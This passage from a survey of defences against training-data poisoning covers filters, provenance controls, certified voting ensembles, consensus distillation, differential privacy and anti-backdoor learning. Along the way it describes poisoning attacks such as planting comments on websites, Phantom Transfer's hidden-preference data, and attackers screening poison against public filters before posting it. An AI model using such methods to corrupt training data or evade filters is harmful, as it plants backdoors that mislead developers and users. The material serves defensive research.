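The filters that developers use on web text do little better. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared poison from three published attacks with clean versions of the same text. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poison survived. The researchers also tested text from Poison Fountain, the campaign to sabotage AI training. The quality classifier used for DCLM, a public pretraining dataset, accepted 42.6% of this text but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Such a classifier judges how well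 a text is written, so it can accept false statements that are well written.

*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, did much better. It looks for patterns across the whole dataset, such as recurring text, because a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples act together. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. It doesn't require training the victim's model first. But some attacks designed to evade it succeeded, and it also discarded examples from datasets that contained no poison.

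### How much planted text survives

An attacker who plants text on the web can't be sure that it will reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into saved copies of the pages. The program that extracts text from web pages kept the comments in 71.9% of cases. Of those pages, 5.5% then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, another public pretraining dataset. The overall chance is

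0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The filters discard most web pages, whether or not an attacker has altered them. They rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so the 94.5% figure is little evidence that they detect poisoning.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But 250 such pages may not be enough, because the planted text averaged 37.5 words, much less than the poison in the 250-document study.

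Poisoned text in automated advertisements almost never reaches the training set, because the program that extracts page text doesn't capture it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

### Poison with no visible trace

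Poisoned data is hardest to filter when every example looks harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to answer ordinary requests briefly, and gave it a hidden instruction to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, with entries such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Other models fine-tuned on it still came to favour the subject.

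None of the 11 filters and other data treatments consistently stopped the attack. They included spectral signatures, activation clustering, and a judge given the subject and an exact description of how the attack worked. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't reliably help either. Some of these defences did stop older attacks, so poor implementation alone doesn't explain the failures.

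However, all the examples in the main tests were poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a minority that differs from the rest, and these tests had no clean majority. The attack's strength also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack is therefore most dangerous when one supplier provides much of a fine-tuning dataset, and less dangerous when an attacker can add only a few documents to a huge collection.

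### What an imperfect filter achieves

A filter can miss some poison and still stop an attack. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the training set contained

260,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155 million documents.

A filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean text would discard 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 1.55 million clean ones. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would be far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a working backdoor in the study.

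Only about one in 6,900 of the discarded documents is poisoned. This low precision hardly matters for filtering, because the developer keeps 99% of the clean text. The loss could be more serious if the filter tends to discard unusual but informative documents, which Halder and colleagues' theory suggests can be especially valuable. Such low precision would make the list of discarded documents useless as evidence for tracing.

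If a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 survive. A filter that catches a share *r* of the poison multiplies the number of documents needed by 1/(1 − *r*), so catching 99% would force the attacker to plant 25,000. The tenfold increase from a 90% filter may be only a nuisance to someone who can publish text automatically. But if the attack relies on comments that survive 0.13% of the time, adding that filter raises the number of attempts from about 190,000 to 1.9 million, which site owners are more likely to notice.

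This calculation also assumes the attacker keeps using the same kind of poison. Graf and colleagues assume attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it. Such an attacker can post only the documents that pass, and then the 90% no longer applies. A developer can make this harder by keeping part of the filter secret.

### Controlling where data comes from

Provenance controls record where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They don't require the defender to recognise poisoned data. The simplest is a fixed snapshot, a stored copy of the dataset that every later training run uses. A cryptographic hash of each file reveals any change.

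A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash. It can't reveal poison that was already there, such as a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot.

Source records let a developer limit how much any one supplier contributes. This should help against attacks like Phantom Transfer, which depend on the share of poisoned data. It helps less against poison in website comments, because an attacker can spread them over thousands of respectable sites. The records would correctly name each site but not the person who wrote the comment. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance controls with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

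In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published non-binding guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to track the origin of their data in a signed record that nobody can alter, and to use hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering.

Articles 10 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data properly, which includes documenting how they collected it and where it came from. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 15(5) mentions data poisoning by name and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Neither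 article prescribes a particular filter or a minimum detection rate.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

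## Training methods that limit what poison can do

Filters let some poison through, and a developer can't tell how much. Robust training is meant to limit the effect of the poison that remains. A developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, add noise that hides each example's contribution, or look for poison during training and counter it.

### One vote per poisoned example

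*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every input. This resembles the sharding used to reduce retraining when data is deleted, but its purpose is to limit how many votes an attacker can change. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so a poisoned example can't move others to different parts and affects only one model. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

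Suppose 50 models vote on a picture. Label A gets 33 votes, B gets 14 and other labels get three. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for A into a vote for B. Nine changed votes leave A ahead by 24 to 23, and a tenth puts B ahead. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer is safe against

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋

changes, apart from an adjustment for ties. The brackets mean rounding down. A change here means adding or deleting one example. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different part. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers nine added pictures but only four altered ones.

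The guarantee also applies even if the models whose votes the defender sees are already poisoned. If the attacker added at most nine examples, deleting them all would still leave A as the answer, so the defender doesn't need to unlearn anything for this picture. The same is true of a picture with a trigger. The defender doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, but the certificate is useful only if there are few of them.

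Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and can certify against a given number of changes. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy was 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
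| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

An ensemble of *k* models can never certify more than *k*/2 changes. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. This hardly matters for digits, where each of the 3,000 models trained on about 20 pictures and was right only half the time, but their joint vote was right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder, and most attacks on it described so far used hundreds of poisoned pictures, far more than the nine that 50 models can certify.

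The loss of accuracy is greater still on a task with many classes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.53% of the test pictures correctly, an ensemble of three 35.92%, and an ensemble of 16 18.29%. Computation was less of a problem, because they made the networks narrower as the number of models increased. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, but classifying the 50,000 test pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14.

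### What voting stops in practice

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, but real attacks usually need more. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor that puts a black patch in the middle of a picture and changes its label. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Patch | Poisoned pictures | Single network | 16 networks voting |
|---|---|---|---|
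| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

With 16 models, the defence can guarantee resistance to at most eight changes to the training set, but the models withstood thousands of pictures with the one-pixel trigger. Wang and Feizi explain that an attack tends to weaken when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poison stays the same, because the model sees fewer poisoned examples. Each of the 16 networks saw only about 80 of the 1,281 poisoned pictures. A conspicuous patch needs fewer examples to take effect, so 1,281 pictures with the patch corrupted nearly all the networks.

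Suppose a developer split the training text among 20 language models that vote on each answer, and corrupting each model took 250 poisoned documents, as in the 250-document study. If the poisoned documents were spread evenly, an attacker would have to plant about 5,000 to corrupt all 20 models. A filter that caught 95% of the poison would also multiply the number of documents needed by 20. But with the text split, each model would learn from only a twentieth of it, and the developer would have to run all 20 models for every answer. None of the voting studies described here pretrained language models in this way.

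### Stronger certificates

Some certificates are stronger because they assume a weaker attacker. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 392 changed labels, and accuracy without an attack was 89.02%.

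Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. In the 50-model example, an attacker must change ten votes to make B win. If changing each vote requires changing five labels, the attacker must change 50, so the certificate covers up to 49 changed labels instead of nine.

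Counting this way can let a few models certify more changed labels than many. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. Both are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of classifier. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, whereas 1,000 voting models can certify at most 500 under the standard rule. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

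*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) presents a defence that trains each model on a random sample of the data and adds noise to the pictures. A small sample contains few poisoned pictures, and the noise hides small alterations to those that remain. On a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, certified accuracy was above 45% against a backdoor in 2% of the training pictures. An earlier method that added noise but used all the data could not certify any predictions when more than 0.5% of the training pictures were poisoned.

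The gain depends on the attacker making only small alterations. On the full set of digits, doubling the permitted alteration removed nearly all the advantage over sampling without noise. The method also needs a lot of computation because it uses 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Splitting the data works worst when there is little of it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on networks that learn from graphs, such as citation links between papers. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions could be certified against even one change.

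The number of usable parts is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples one model needs to do the task well. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) implies that this limit is close to fundamental. If the conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible comes within a constant factor of the best achievable defence.

### Voting on a language model's words

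A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes many tokens, each of which depends on those before it. If an attacker changes one token, all the models continue from a different text, and the certificates for later tokens no longer apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on one token at a time and certifies a passage only as strongly as its weakest token.

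Many changes to a text are harmless, so certification can also target particular harmful outputs. Suppose the three remaining votes in the 50-model example all went to C, a dangerous answer. An attacker needs to change only ten votes to make B win, but 16 to make C win outright, which would leave C ahead of A by 19 to 17.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model with about one billion parameters on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid call. This certificate applies whether the ensemble's original choice was right or wrong. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

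Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Certificates for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. With simple voting, the ensembles could guarantee on average about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. They did better against a real attack. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name or topic, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.73% of the time on ensembles.

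As with sharding, a backdoor in the pretrained model that all the voters start from would affect them all, and the certificate doesn't cover this case.

### Learning only what several sources teach

Counting poisoned examples helps little when a supplier has poisoned everything it delivered, as in Phantom Transfer. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) count suppliers instead. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each supplier's data, have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the training prompts, and then fine-tune a fresh model on those answers.

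The simplest version scores each possible next token by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Suppose one teacher starts 95% of its answers with "Eagle:" and another starts 95% with "Topaz:". Both start the other 5% normally, so neither ever uses the other's word. Averaging their probabilities would leave each planted word in 47.5% of answers. The lowest probability is zero for both words and 5% for the normal start, which rescaling raises to 100%.

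When teachers disagree this much, the result depends on small leftover probabilities. Another version therefore keeps the original model's score for a token unless all the teachers have raised it or all have lowered it. Other versions accept behaviour that only some teachers have learned, or that the teachers express in different words.

Narang and colleagues tested the procedure on planted words like these, a preference for pandas or eagles hidden in lists of numbers, and harmful medical advice. They report that the final model kept the useful behaviour common to the suppliers' data and suppressed the unwanted behaviour. The procedure requires extra training and a new answer to every prompt, but the developer then runs only one model.

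The method works only if the developer knows which supplier provided each example and more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker who controls several supposedly independent suppliers can break the second condition. The method is designed for fine-tuning data from known suppliers and would be hard to apply to pretraining data from the web.

### Clipping and noise

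Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the outcome of training. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned example. If *D* and *D*′ differ by one example, then for every set *T* of possible models,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *T*) ≤ e^ε P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *T*).

Certified removal sets a similar limit on the difference between the model after removal and one retrained without the removed data. Differential privacy applies the limit during training, to every possible example, so the developer doesn't need a forget set. Practical versions allow the limit to fail with a small probability.

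The training program changes the ordinary training step in two ways. First, it computes a separate gradient for each example and clips any that is longer than a limit *C*, shortening it to that length. Second, after summing the gradients, it adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each parameter's total. Clipping limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

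The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows, because each one multiplies the bound by e^ε. Suppose ε = 1 and clean training would produce a model that misreads a certain stop sign in 0.1% of training runs. One poisoned example can raise this to at most 0.27%, three to 2%, and six to 40%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack. Holding 250 poisoned examples to the 0.27% limit would require ε = 0.004 and roughly 250 times as much noise.

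Many poisoned examples together can outweigh noise that would hide a single one. In a training run of 1,000 steps that uses each example once, with σ = 1, the noise from the separate steps partly cancels out and adds up to about √1000 × *C*, or 32*C*, in any given direction. One poisoned example pushes the parameters by at most *C*, which is small compared with the noise. If 250 poisoned examples all push in the same direction, their total can reach 250*C*, nearly eight times the noise.

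By the same calculation, ten poisoned examples would push only about a third as hard as the noise. A model might therefore resist them in an experiment, even though the bound for ten examples at ε = 1 is a factor of about 22,000. The experiment would show only that the tested attack failed, whereas the bound covers every possible attack. Voting also stops more poisoning in practice than it is certified to stop.

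Other researchers have used differential privacy to certify models against poisoning. According to Rose and Oprea, early work certified a model's overall accuracy, and later work improved the analysis of groups of examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers certificates for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy in one framework.

Clipping and noise also weaken what the model learns from rare but genuine examples. Computing a separate gradient for each example requires more computing resources. Unlike the other methods in this section, differential privacy has been used in a full pretraining run. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained with differential privacy to protect privacy. Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

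### Catching poison during training

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), introduced in 2021, uses the fact that a network often learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise ordinary objects. A white square that always appears with the same label is easy to learn, so the error on poisoned pictures falls early. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) says that ABL widens the gap in error between poisoned and clean pictures during training, isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest error and then unlearns them.

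ABL isolates a fixed share of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned, so without poison it unlearns the easiest clean pictures. That probably explains why it did so much damage to the nearly unpoisoned models in Xu and colleagues' control experiment.

Li's method for fine-tuning vision transformers finds the poison with a second network, made of the first few layers of a pretrained transformer. Because this network is shallow, it learns shortcuts more easily than real objects. After training on the untrusted data, it screens each picture before the main network uses it. If the shallow network is less than 95% confident in its answer, the main network learns from the picture normally. Otherwise the picture goes into a queue. Whenever the queue contains enough pictures for a batch, the main network unlearns them by gradient ascent, then returns to ordinary training. The ascent steps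 are larger when the main network's error on the previous queued batch was low, a sign that it was learning the backdoor.

Li compared the confidence threshold with ABL's approach, which selects a fixed share of the pictures (here 10%), on CIFAR-10 poisoned with a *BadNets* patch. Each cell shows the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged, then the share of poisoned pictures missed.

| Poisoned share of the data | Fixed share of 10% | Confidence threshold |
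|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.68% / 25.30% | 9.16% / 24.90% |
| 10% | 0.80% / 7.22% | 5.62% / 5.30% |
| 20% | 0.00% / 50.00% | 4.71% / 5.17% |

A fixed share of 10% can't contain all the poison when 20% of the data is poisoned. The threshold avoids this problem, but it still misses a quarter of the poison when only 2% of the data is. In a set of 50,000 pictures, it would then miss about 250 poisoned ones and flag nearly 4,500 clean ones.

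Li tested the full method against 11 backdoor attacks without trusted clean data. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 31.46% on CIFAR-10 and 33.83% on Tiny ImageNet compared with existing defences, and clean accuracy stayed high. Training and running the shallow network adds some computation, but the developer deploys only the main network.

These methods combine filtering, training and unlearning. ABL lets the model learn the poison, then removes it using a forget set compiled during training. In Li's method, the main network never learns from the flagged pictures in the ordinary way, so gradient ascent mainly counters what the network learns from poison that the screen missed. Unlearning is therefore more than a repair step. In Goel and colleagues' tests, 100 undetected poisoned pictures were enough to maintain a backdoor, so discarding the flagged pictures and training on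 the rest would probably not have stopped an attack that left 250 undetected.

Attackers can defeat this kind of defence with poison that the model learns slowly. Li found that attacks with a lower success rate can get past it, because the shallow network is less confident about the poisoned pictures. Clean-label poison such as Witches' Brew may also get past it, since its pictures have no shared trigger that would make them unusually easy to learn.

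ABL and Li's method were designed for images, and looking for examples with low error could fail badly in language-model pretraining. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study consisted largely of random tokens, which no model can learn to predict, so a search for low-error documents would rank them among the last to inspect.
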